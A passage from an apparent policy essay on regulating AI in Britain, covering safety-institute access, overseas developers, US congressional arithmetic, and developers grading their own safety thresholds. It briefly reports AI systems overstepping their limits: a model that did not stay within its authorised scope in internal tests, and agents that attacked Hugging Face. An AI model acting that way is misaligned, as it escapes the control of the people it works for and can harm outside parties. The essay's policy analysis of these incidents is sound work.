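If a finding could cost developers a month of sales, they might become more guarded about the prototypes and internal documents they now share voluntarily. Separating the institute from the regulator only partly solves this, because the institute would still pass its findings on.

But a safety body that cannot stop anything may still be refused access, as both the US nuclear weapons safety board and the British institute were in 2026. A legal minimum of access, such as receiving every new model four weeks before release, would protect the institute from sudden refusals. The institute might lose some informal help in exchange, though nobody has measured how much.

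### Developers in other countries

*Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, which are beyond the reach of British law. Ritchie and colleagues observe that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. If Britain banned the model in the example, the developer could still release it everywhere else on 15 March, and criminals abroad could use it against British companies.

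Models that anyone can download, which Chinese companies increasingly release, are harder to regulate. Once people have copied such a model, no regulator can recall it, so regulators can only usefully act before the release. A British regulator could do little about a release in China. This strengthens the case for an international agreement, and Britain should not expect a new regulator to control every dangerous model that reaches the country.

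California is in a stronger position, because some of the largest developers are based there. The federal government has more power still, but President Trump opposes binding AI rules. After the November elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to the podcaster Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps a shutdown power might win that many votes, while a strong general AI bill probably would not.

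### Letting developers judge themselves

Without binding rules, each developer chooses its own limits and decides whether it has crossed them. Developers assured British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence the MPs heard showed that the companies use different safety thresholds.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how uncertain such judgements can be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after METR's second study, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating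 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in, which a company that wanted to hide the question would not have done. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, and it did not have to act when METR disagreed. In the example, the developer could likewise decide that its own safety policy allows the faulty filter.

The best evidence that developers restrain themselves concerns OpenAI. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to do this, and giving up a major product launch is a much bigger sacrifice than repairing a filter.

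The decision is weaker evidence about how developers treat outside findings. OpenAI was acting on its own tests. It also made the decision about two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when another incident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to agree, and it could reverse the decision. A smaller developer that is short of money and has had no public scandal might choose differently.

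Hatheway (2026) made a similar objection in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* in May, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. She argued that a system is not a safety regime if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. The same objection applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI could reconsider without showing its test results to anyone if a rival released a comparable model.
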